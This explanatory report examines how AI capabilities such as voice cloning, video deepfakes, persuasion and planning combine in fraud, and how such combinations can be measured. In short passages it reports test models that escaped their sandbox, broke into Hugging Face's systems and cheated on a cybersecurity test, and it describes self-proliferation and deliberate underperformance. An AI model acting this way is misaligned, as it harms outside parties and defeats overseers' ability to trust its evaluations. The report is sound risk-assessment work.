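# Dangerous Capability Combinations in Multimodal AI Systems

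## What is a dangerous combination of capabilities?

AI systems can now hold a conversation, imitate a particular person's voice, write working software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each of these abilities has harmful uses, and developers and government institutes test for them, often one at a time. A dangerous capability combination is a set of two or more such abilities that contribute to the same harmful outcome. In AI risk assessment, the central question about such a set is whether it enables more harm than someone would expect from looking at each ability separately.

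An alleged business fraud shows how capabilities can work together. On November 5, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of taking part in the theft of about $129 million from companies around the world. The men allegedly used software that imitates voices and faces, which the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls "super intelligence." These are still allegations, and US requests for extradition are pending.

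Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that the alleged scheme targeted employees with authority to transfer large sums. An email in the chief executive's name asked the employee for help with a confidential deal. Software also imitated the executive's voice, and sometimes the face, in a phone or video call, according to the court documents behind ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The fraudsters then sent the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, usually one of the accused men with a handwritten script. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, writes that the script was meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. The employee wired the money on the fake lawyer's instructions.

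The fraudsters had to learn about a target, sound like someone the target trusted, win agreement, and use the access they had gained. According to the published account, AI supplied only the voice and the face, and people did the rest. But AI could also help with the other stages. A model that searches and summarises public information could pick the target, and one that converses persuasively could play the lawyer. The fraudsters relied on the employee's own authority to pay, so they didn't have to break into a computer. If they had needed something on a protected network, the last stage would have required skill in attacking computers. Coordinating all the stages over days or weeks would require long-horizon planning.

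An earlier case is harder to interpret. The South China Morning Post reported that in January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like that officer and other staff. According to the police account in Business Insider India, fraudsters had faked them from publicly available recordings. The employee put aside his initial suspicions, according to Fortune (2024), and made 15 transfers worth about $25.6 million. Nobody knows what he would have done after an ordinary phone call, so we can't be sure the video made the difference. Most of the terms below exist to make that sort of comparison precise.

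### Capabilities, chains and uplift

A *capability* is something a model or system can do, such as imitate a voice, when someone prompts it properly, equips it and gives it enough attempts. These conditions matter because a clumsy test can miss an ability that is present. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to write out intermediate steps could significantly raise its performance.

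CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank, offers a workable test: a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can produce large amounts of propaganda may make no difference to a group that has no audience.

An *attack chain* is the ordered series of stages an attack must pass through, from choosing a target to causing harm. Edelson describes an attack from October 2024 in which every deception worked, and an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer. The theft failed at the last stage, when the firm's operations department stopped the transfer. The stage that most limits an attack's success is its *bottleneck*, and help with other stages achieves little while the bottleneck remains.

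*Uplift* is the increase in what an actor achieves with an AI system over what the same actor achieves with the tools already available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

The people without AI can still use search engines and manuals, since comparing the model's users with people who lack these resources would overstate the model's effect. If novices complete 4% of a set of tasks without the model and 20% with it, U is 5. If they complete none without it and some with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system has made a new kind of actor capable of the task. U should be reported with the completion rates because it doesn't show the starting point, and an increase from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives 5.

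Uplift at one stage of a task doesn't necessarily help people complete the whole task. CSIS compares two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The studies differ in more than their setting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause, but we would expect these results if laboratory work were the bottleneck.

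*Marginal risk* is the additional risk a model creates beyond that from tools people already have. Unlike uplift, it depends on how many people use the tool and how well others defend themselves. Cheap voice cloning might give a skilled mimic almost no uplift but still add substantial marginal risk if thousands of would-be fraudsters who can't imitate voices started using it.

An actor who uses several capabilities at once may gain some uplift that none of them provides alone. This is called *compositional uplift*. For example, a call using only a cloned voice might fail because the victim asks a question and gets no sensible reply, and a call using only fluent conversation might fail because the victim doesn't know the caller. A call that uses both might often succeed. Whether real pairs of capabilities behave this way has to be tested, and the comparison can be stated exactly in statistical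 terms.

### Thresholds, affordances and propensities

A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance to apply safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind uses these thresholds. The company identifies the level of capability at which misuse could occur, then maps that level to a score on a set of test tasks. A model that scores lower needs no special protection against that misuse.

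The mapping depends on how well the thresholds are worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model meets the threshold if its instruction gives a non-expert "material uplift", enough to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. The developer proposes controlled trials to measure the uplift but does not specify how much counts as material.

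An *affordance* is something a deployment lets a model do, such as use tools, place calls, spend money or keep memory. A language model in a chat window can write the script for a phone call, and with access to a phone line the same model can also make the call. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so testing a model without its affordances can miss the danger.

*Propensity* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from its ability to do so. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks model providers to consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. CSET's example of a propensity is the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. In a more alarming example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated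 environment. According to CSIS, they broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed a propensity to attack an outside company in order to pass a test, as well as the capability to do so.

The second fact matters less for deliberate misuse, because a human supplies the bad intention. The danger then depends mostly on whether the model tends to refuse.

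### What makes a system multimodal

A *multimodal system* takes in or produces speech, images, video or the contents of a screen as well as text. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that such systems can therefore operate in more environments and help with more kinds of task. A text-only model, for example, can write a script for an impostor but can't speak it on a phone call.

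Engineers build these systems in two ways, and telling them apart requires distinguishing a model from a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the distinction with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a single model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes and abilities with a chat interface, web access and other software.

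An automated telephone agent can be built from several models or from one. In the first design, one model transcribes the person's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Each hand-over adds a short delay, and the transcript loses the person's tone and hesitations. A single model that processes sound directly can take in the tone along with the words and answer in speech, without a transcript. The person on the phone may not be able to tell which kind of agent is calling.

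Evaluators need to distinguish a single model from an agent assembled from separate components. A single model has one developer, who can test speech and reasoning together. In an assembled agent, the speech synthesiser and the language model may come from different companies, and each company can test its own part thoroughly without ever testing the complete calling agent.

### Where capabilities combine

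Capabilities can combine within a single model. If a general-purpose model can write persuasively, program and plan, a user can draw on all three abilities in a single session. This is the easiest case to assess, at least in principle, because the developer has access to everything relevant before release.

Capabilities can also combine across the parts of one system. Developers turn a model into an AI agent by adding scaffolding, software that gives it memory, a browser or control of a computer and lets it plan and act in repeated steps. The combination depends largely on these affordances and can change after release whenever someone adds a tool. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend testing models both with and without such additions.

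The capabilities can also be in separate models that have nothing in common except the person using them. A fraudster might clone a voice with one company's product and write the dialogue with another's. The $129 million scheme worked roughly this way, with people in place of some of the models. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply a capability that a model lacks. They also concede that a model might use as tools other models that were built after evaluators tested it.

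No developer can rule out that last kind of combination by examining its own product. If a fraudster joins three products together, each supplier sees only part of the misuse. The fraudster is still responsible for the harm, so it counts as misuse rather than a structural risk. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "structural risks" for harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system's controls would have prevented.

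### The origin of the idea

Evaluation for dangerous capabilities became a programme in May 2023, when Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published their proposal. They asked developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it had the propensity to do so. Extreme harm meant damage on a scale such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the fraud described above would cause.

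"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's control, acquire money and computing power, and keep AI systems running). The list reflects its date in that it includes impersonating a human but does not mention voices, faces or video.

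In their original proposal, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that "the most risky scenarios will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together" and called for research into which combinations would be worst. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its whole "capability profile" would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They gave no method for working out when a profile is enough.

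The tests that followed measured each capability separately. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) has a table with separate rows for offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, and self-proliferation, and it promised a fuller paper. Google DeepMind published that paper in March 2024, with separate tests for persuasion, cyber-security, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (roughly, a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation). This approach is practical because each area needs its own experts and tasks, and a separate score is easier to track from one model to the next.

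Even so, the areas were not fully separate. According to the cybersecurity row of the Gemini table, the models solved various entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer-range exploration and planning, so a weakness in one listed capability lowered the score in another. Self-proliferation is itself a combination of capabilities. As Shevlane and colleagues describe it, it could involve exploiting a software flaw or winning over an engineer, then earning money, then renting computers. The Gemini agents did not come close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks, but that result doesn't show which capability they lacked or whether a human accomplice could have supplied it.

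## When is a combination more dangerous than its parts?

Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to judge a model by its whole capability profile, but separate test scores don't determine how dangerous a profile is, because two capabilities that add nothing to each other in one attack can be decisive together in another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises this problem for properties that might let an AI system escape human control. Researchers mostly test these properties one at a time, which can understate or overstate the risk if the properties interact. For example, a model might need situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) before it could deliberately underperform on a test. If evaluators found no deliberate underperformance in a model without that awareness, they would learn little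 about a later model that had it.

### Four relations between capabilities

Some attacks need two capabilities together (an AND relation), as the impostor's phone call needs both a cloned voice and fluent conversation. Others need only one of the two (an OR relation). For example, an attacker could read a company's email by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting a flaw in the software, and someone who can already do one gains little from the other.

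When two capabilities work separately, their effects add. If fake emails deceive some employees and fake phone calls deceive different ones, the number of victims is the sum of the two groups. One capability can also amplify another. The ability to plan over several weeks doesn't persuade anyone by itself, but it could help a persuasive caller reach the right employee at the right moment.

How much danger a combination adds depends on the attack as well as on the capabilities. Skill in breaking into computers would have added little to the alleged $129 million fraud, but it might be essential for attacking a protected network.

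A formula for compositional uplift separates these cases. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, but here U has to be a difference: the success rate with a capability minus the success rate with existing tools. Then:

compositional uplift = U(A and B) − U(A) − U(B)

Written out in success rates, this becomes:

p(both) − p(A only) − p(B only) + p(neither)

The last term has a plus sign because each U already has the baseline subtracted, and the formula subtracts two of them. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), an introduction for researchers who study how causes of disease combine, uses the same expression to measure interaction on the additive scale. The table applies the formula to invented success rates.

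| Relation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Compositional uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required (AND) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | +40 points |
| Either will do (OR) | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | −40 points |
| Effects add | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0 points |
| B amplifies A | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% | +30 points |

Compositional uplift measures the error in predicting the combined result by adding up the separate ones. It doesn't measure how dangerous the combination is overall, since an attacker with both capabilities succeeds 40% of the time in every row. A negative value isn't necessarily reassuring. If a safeguard removes capability A, the AND attack drops to 0%, but the OR attack still succeeds 40% of the time.

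### A three-stage attack

Suppose a fraudster has to reach an employee, win that person's trust and get a payment past the company's checks. If the chances of success at these stages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next, the whole attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of the time.

If the fraudster uses an AI system that doubles the chance of reaching the employee, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. A different system that doubles only the chance of winning trust also gives a 6% success rate. With both systems, the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12%. The joint gain is 9 percentage points, while the separate gains add up to 6, so the compositional uplift is 3 points. If a regulator allowed any gain of up to 5 points and tested each system alone, both would pass, although together they exceed the limit.

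Yet neither system makes the other work better. Doubling the chance of winning trust doubles the overall success rate whether or not the fraudster has also improved the first stage. Together, the two improvements make the attack 2 × 2 = 4 times as likely to succeed, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. The extra 3 points appear only because the second doubling starts from 6% instead of 3%.

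This holds for any chain of independent stages. If the baseline success rate is p, and two capabilities multiply the chances at different stages by r and s, then:

compositional uplift = prs − pr − ps + p = p(r − 1)(s − 1)

Compositional uplift in such a chain is positive whenever both capabilities help and the baseline isn't zero, so a positive value isn't evidence that the pair is special. The size of the uplift does matter, and it depends heavily on the baseline. If the attack succeeded 0.03% of the time at baseline, the same two doublings would produce a compositional uplift of only 0.03 percentage points.

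If the chance of getting past the company's checks is zero, that stage is a bottleneck, and the attack always fails, however good the fraudster becomes at reaching and persuading employees. The failed theft from the New York investment firm was close to this case. If a third capability then raises the chance of passing the checks back to 0.5, it adds 3 points to the overall success rate of a fraudster with no other help and 12 points to that of one who already has both AI systems. Until then, tests of the two earlier systems on the blocked attack would have shown no uplift.

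Evaluators should enter a zero, though, only if nobody else can supply what the model lacks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to multiplying all risk factors together by default, because a single zero then makes the total risk zero. A model with no direct access to tools can still cause harm if a person acts on its output. In the fraud example, the AI system might be useless at the last stage, but a corrupt employee could complete it easily.

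The assumption that stages are independent is also a simplification, and estimates for real attack chains have to account for dependence between stages. An employee who found the caller's voice slightly odd might check the payment details more carefully, lowering the attack's odds at the next stage. A better voice would then help at both stages and could improve the attack's overall odds by more than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

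### Why a claim of synergy must name its scale

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *A Tutorial on Interaction* uses lung cancer data from a 1986 study. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both.

On the additive scale, the interaction is strongly positive, at 4.5 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points. On the ratio scale, it is negative. Smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, so if the two effects multiplied, people with both exposures would have had over 50 times the baseline risk. They had about 41 times, or 0.78 of the expected multiple. A report could therefore accurately describe the combined effect as larger than the sum of the separate effects or as smaller than their product.

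If two factors each have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Saying only that two AI capabilities "interact" therefore adds little to saying that both matter.

The right scale depends on the question. For decisions about preventing harm, *A Tutorial on Interaction* favours the additive scale, because it shows how many cases an action would prevent. Removing asbestos exposure would lower the risk by 3.55 points among smokers and by only 0.56 points among non-smokers, so smokers' homes should come first. Ranking by risk ratio would wrongly put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplied their risk by more. The same reasoning applies to the three-stage fraud, where a safeguard that cancels the improvement in reaching employees prevents 6 successful frauds per hundred attempts if the fraudsters also have the persuasive system, and 3 if they don't.

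The ratio scale is more useful for asking whether one capability makes another more effective. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a research review on childhood developmental disorders, adopts a multiplicative model because its risk factors act at successive stages. An attack chain also has successive stages. If the two AI systems together had raised the fraud's success rate to 20% instead of 12%, the difference would suggest an effect beyond ordinary multiplication, such as a good first contact making people easier to persuade. The numbers alone couldn't identify the reason. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, guidance for medical researchers, gives a similar warning that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

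Even with the same capabilities, compositional uplift also depends on which outcome the attacker cares about. Suppose the fraudster can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. The chance of at least one success is already about 95% with no AI system, and it rises to 99.8% with either system alone and almost 100% with both. Compositional uplift is about −4 points, because there is hardly any room left for improvement. If the fraudster instead wants as many successes as possible, the expected number is 3 with no AI system, 6 with either system alone and 12 with both, so compositional uplift is 3 additional successful frauds.

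Synergy has competing definitions. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a synergy ratio for people working with AI, which divides their joint performance by that of the better of the two working alone. Any value above 1 counts as synergy. For the table's row where the effects add, the ratio would be 40 ÷ 20 = 2, which counts as synergy even though the compositional uplift is zero.

Dividing uplift between capabilities can also hide their interaction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits total uplift among risk factors using Shapley values, a game theory method whose shares add up to the total. In the three-stage fraud, each AI system would get 4.5 of the 9 points, and those shares would not show that 3 points depended on having both systems.

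*A Tutorial on Interaction* recommends reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales. The simplest way for evaluators to do this is to publish success rates with neither capability, each one alone, and both, although measuring all four rates precisely takes a larger experiment than testing one capability.

### Spera's theorem

These calculations all start from two capabilities that someone has already decided to study together. An AI agent may have dozens of tools, and its developer may not know which sets of them are dangerous. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats this as a problem of logic and asks what else an agent can come to do, given what it can do now.

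Each capability is a node in a network. In an ordinary network, an arrow from one node to another means that having the first capability is enough to obtain the second. Spera replaces the arrows with *hyperedges*, which can start from several nodes and apply only when all those capabilities are present. In Spera's travel example, an agent that can book both a flight and a hotel can also issue an itinerary, but neither ability is enough by itself.

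The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities an agent can reach from A. The computation starts with A, adds the results of every hyperedge whose preconditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. It always ends because the number of capabilities is finite. Spera counts a set as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof that two safe sets can be unsafe together needs just three capabilities, u1, u2 and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only hyperedge runs from u1 and u2 jointly to f. The closures are:

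- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe

This is a pure AND relation. If success means reaching f, the success rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so the compositional uplift is 100 points, the maximum. This result can't occur in a network of ordinary arrows, where anything reachable from two sets together is reachable from at least one of them alone.

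The theorem shows that a system can be unsafe even if each of its components has passed a safety check. It doesn't show how often this happens. Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is old, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain access by combining permissions. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera derives the same result from a single rule of the form "p and q together imply r". Datalog is a logical language for querying databases. The failure can arise in any system that has rules of this form.

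In the more ambitious practical proposal, a developer would list the smallest unsafe sets in advance, then check each new group of tools or agents against the list. Working out the list can be extremely slow for large systems, but each check afterwards is quick. The method requires a complete map of the hyperedges. If the developer in the three-node example didn't know that u1 and u2 together lead to f, the method would certify the pair as safe. Spera leaves open how reliably software could learn these dependencies from records of agents at work, which is arguably the hardest part of the problem.

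The framework also omits much that matters in real attacks. It assumes that hyperedges always fire and that agents never lose a capability. Adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe, so the framework cannot represent a defensive tool that blocks an attack.

One of Spera's supporting theorems is wrong. It states that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so a new capability never extends the closure more when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller one. But in the three-node example, adding u2 to an empty set extends the closure by one capability, while adding u2 to a set that contains u1 extends it by two. The mistake doesn't affect the proof about safe sets, but it removes the guarantee Spera gives for a shortcut that picks capabilities one at a time.

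### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera looked for AND relations in 900 records of AI agents or planners using several tools, taken from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one appeared in 42.6% of the records overall, including 47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench.

These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint dependencies are common in tool use but doesn't show that dangerous ones are. The figure is also uncertain because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench and, as Spera concedes, may have counted too many or too few. Two people labelled a 10% sample by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that the rule was right. The follow-up paper also attributes the same percentage to sessions in a telecoms deployment, which conflicts with the original description of the data.

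In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities. The 651 skills that passed an individual safety check form 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of these pairs because their combined abilities matched at least one of ten forbidden patterns. After a human reviewer audited 200 of the matches, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% of all matches were real risks. With a further assumption, they estimated that about 4% of all pairs were risky.

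Checking each skill separately would have missed every one of those pairs. But a simple check of combined abilities would have raised mostly false alarms, so the presence of two abilities together isn't enough to establish a threat. When Wang and colleagues tested selected cases with real models, some models carried out a harmful request and others refused. The installed skills determined what a model could do, but the outcome depended mainly on the model's propensities.

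### Gradual thresholds

In Spera's framework a capability is either present or absent, whereas a cloned voice can be more or less convincing. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a model for capabilities that come in degrees. It gives each route to catastrophe a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each z is the level of one factor, such as a capability or the access a system has. The starting point is b₀. The coefficient bᵢ sets how much factor i contributes by itself, and bᵢⱼ sets how much more factors i and j contribute when both are high, with each pair counted once. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

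The curve can produce a strong interaction even when the formula contains no interaction term. Suppose b₀ is −4, each of two capabilities adds 3, and the pairwise coefficient is zero. The score is 0.02 with neither capability, 0.27 with either one and 0.88 with both. The compositional uplift is +0.36, because the second capability pushes the total up the steep part of the curve. Someone who tested each capability alone might have expected a score of about 0.5 for the combination.

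The reverse can also happen. If b₀ is 0, each capability adds 2 and the pairwise coefficient is +1, the scores are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.99. The same calculation gives −0.27 despite the positive coefficient, because either capability alone already brings the score near its ceiling. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a positive coefficient describes an interaction inside the curve and doesn't guarantee one in the result.

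This model can't represent a strict requirement, since σ never reaches zero. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that they haven't calibrated the curve or its coefficients, and that the score isn't a probability. The model illustrates how danger could rise sharply without any single capability improving suddenly, but it gives no evidence that real systems are near such a point. Calibrating it for the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 would require 36 pairwise coefficients, which evaluators can't obtain by testing each capability separately.

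## How well can current systems impersonate a person?

Experiments rarely test more than one of the three ways an impostor's call can succeed or fail: whether the synthetic voice sounds human, whether it resembles a particular person when someone compares two recordings, and whether a listener believes the caller in context. Whether the listener believes the caller also depends on the story, the timing and the phone number.

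### Sounding human

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) tested whether 22 people in the United States could tell AI voices from human ones in 16 openings of scam calls. Two American men recorded half of the openings, and stock voices from Play.ht, a commercial speech service, read the same scripts for the other half. Each clip lasted 10 to 15 seconds and contained scripted hesitations such as "um". Participants could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and they were right 37.5% of the time.

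Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, which they put at 50%. But they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, and someone picking among three answers at random would be right only a third of the time. A more informative measure is whether people said "AI" more often for synthetic clips than for human ones. By that measure, they had almost no ability to tell the two apart. "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human recordings and only two of the eight synthetic ones. The nine participants who had taken security training did about as badly as everyone else.

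The experiment used two human speakers and 16 clips, so its result may not apply to other voices. Listeners did somewhat better in earlier experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2023 study in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of synthetic clips, and a 2025 study in which listeners were right about 60% of the time. Speech synthesis improved over those years, but the clips and questions also changed, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the improvement.

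### Sounding like a particular person

Voice-cloning software turns a recording of someone's speech into a numerical description of their voice, then uses that description to read any text aloud in the same voice. Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security consultancy Cygenta, says in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) that 12 seconds of audio can be enough, and sometimes only five.

A related method, voice conversion, changes the voice in existing speech and keeps the words. In a live call, this lets a human impostor speak in someone else's voice. A clone that reads text needs a person or a language model to write each reply quickly enough to avoid an awkward pause. Researchers have connected language models to synthetic voices and telephone lines, so live conversation is possible, although this does not show what such callers can extract from people.

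The largest test of resemblance used clones made from clips of about 12 seconds. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether one person had spoken both. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and a specialised commercial system from the company Cartesia made the clones. Listeners answered "same person" for:

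- 69% of pairs with two real recordings of one speaker
- 59% of pairs with a real recording and a clone of that speaker
- 26% of pairs with real recordings of two speakers of the same gender, age bracket and broad accent group

Listeners accepted the clones as the real person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for the real person and 26% for a similar stranger. The clones' acceptance rate was therefore about three quarters of the way from the stranger's to the real person's.

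In 78% of trials, the listener didn't correctly name the first speaker. An employee usually knows the chief executive's voice better than these listeners knew the speakers' voices. Earlier research found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake one speaker for two. This could make them more likely to accept a clone, but they might also notice a wrong intonation that a stranger would miss.

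The 2025 study that Sun and colleagues describe tested both identity and naturalness. Listeners matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The 80% is higher than Tang and Groh's 59%, but this doesn't show that clones have become less convincing, because the two studies used different cloning systems and recordings.

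### Faces and video

Newer systems don't always produce more convincing still images of faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people single photographs and asked whether each was real. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before any training, participants were right 56–58% of the time with faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, and 75–82% with faces made through OpenAI's GPT-5. The GPT-5 images often had an overly polished look that untrained people noticed.

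A short lesson on GPT-5's particular flaws raised accuracy to 94%, while a general lesson on fake faces made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline across the study five months later. Such lessons may help less with the next generator if its flaws are different. The study's pictures were also unretouched and showed invented people. They could illustrate a fake profile, but they don't show how well the same tools copy a known face.

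People do worse with the latest video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 232 sessions with an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students. Each session had 30 silent five-second clips, including older deepfakes and new clips of people speaking in public. Participants labelled 52.6% of the new synthetic clips as fake.

Shykula and colleagues overstate their result when they describe that figure as near chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore." Participants labelled only 24% of the matching real clips as fake, so with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, they would be right about 64% of the time.

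The subtitle does fit one group of clips, which LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, made by continuing from the first frame of a real video. Participants labelled 25.2% of these clips fake, almost the same rate as for genuine footage. Starting from a frame also gives the system a real person's appearance, whereas the clips made from text matched only a written description of someone.

All of these downloadable models were too slow for a live video call, taking between 3 and 33 minutes to make one clip on a high-end processor. Software that changes a live actor's face suits a call better, because the actor supplies the movement and conversation. In the same experiment, people identified 74.5% of fakes from an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces. But they missed at least half of the clips from three of the face-swapping methods, although they judged clips from each of these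 methods fewer than 50 times.

Two smaller studies give similar figures. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a video showed the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% with fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so an employee can't count on feeling unsure when a video is fake.

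### Writing style

Imitating someone's writing takes the least equipment. A language model can work from a few messages placed in its prompt, and an email doesn't have to be written in real time. Readers also have fewer clues to judge by. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were worse at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones when they had only the text than when they had sound or video.

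That experiment compared formats, so it didn't measure how well a model reproduces a colleague's habits. A direct test would show people real messages from someone they know alongside imitations, matched for subject and length. Length matters because a two-line payment request gives a model few chances to get the person's style wrong.

Software that detects AI-generated text would be a weak defence here even if it never made a mistake. The employee needs to know who sent the message, and executives use language models to draft their own emails, so a machine-written message can be genuine.

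### Being believed in context

People can be suspicious of a call and still do what the caller asks. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people often engaged and complied with telephone scams despite voicing suspicion. The Arup employee did the same. A test that counts how many listeners notice something wrong would therefore overestimate how many are safe.

Participants in perception experiments know that some of the voices or videos may be fake. Sun and colleagues report that warning people about fakes affects how well they recognise synthetic speech. Someone answering the phone at work usually has no warning and is thinking about the request, so they could be less accurate at detecting a fake voice.

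On the other hand, the employee, unlike a participant, can ask about yesterday's meeting, call back on a known number or consult a colleague. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker pass these checks, so the accuracy figures above can't be treated as success rates for attacks.

### Detectors and voice checks

Automatic detectors can fail badly when the fakes change. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real video, so 50% is chance. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on the earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only between 44% and 70% on new clips.

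Old training data explains much of the drop. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE, the best of the nine, on clips from one newer generator, its score rose to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 70% on the fourth. Retraining it on a different generator left its average score almost unchanged, and retraining it on a third lowered the average. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general problem, that detectors built for one family of generators do worse on the next.

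People and detectors also struggle with different videos. The table compares human answers with the original GenD-PE, before retraining.

| Generator | Clips people labelled fake | GenD-PE's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, from a real frame | 25.2% | 81.5% |
| Wan 2.2, from a real frame | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5% |

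The two columns use different scales, but their rankings can be compared. The detector did well on the LTX clips, which fooled people about three quarters of the time, and poorly on the Grok clips, which people usually caught. A person and a detector together might therefore catch more than either alone.

It is less clear whether people or detectors are better at identifying synthetic voices. Sun and colleagues describe one large study in which both failed on similar kinds of fake, and another in which detectors mistook genuine speech for fake more often than people did. Such false alarms are a serious problem when fakes are rare. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls will raise about 100 false alarms for every fake call.

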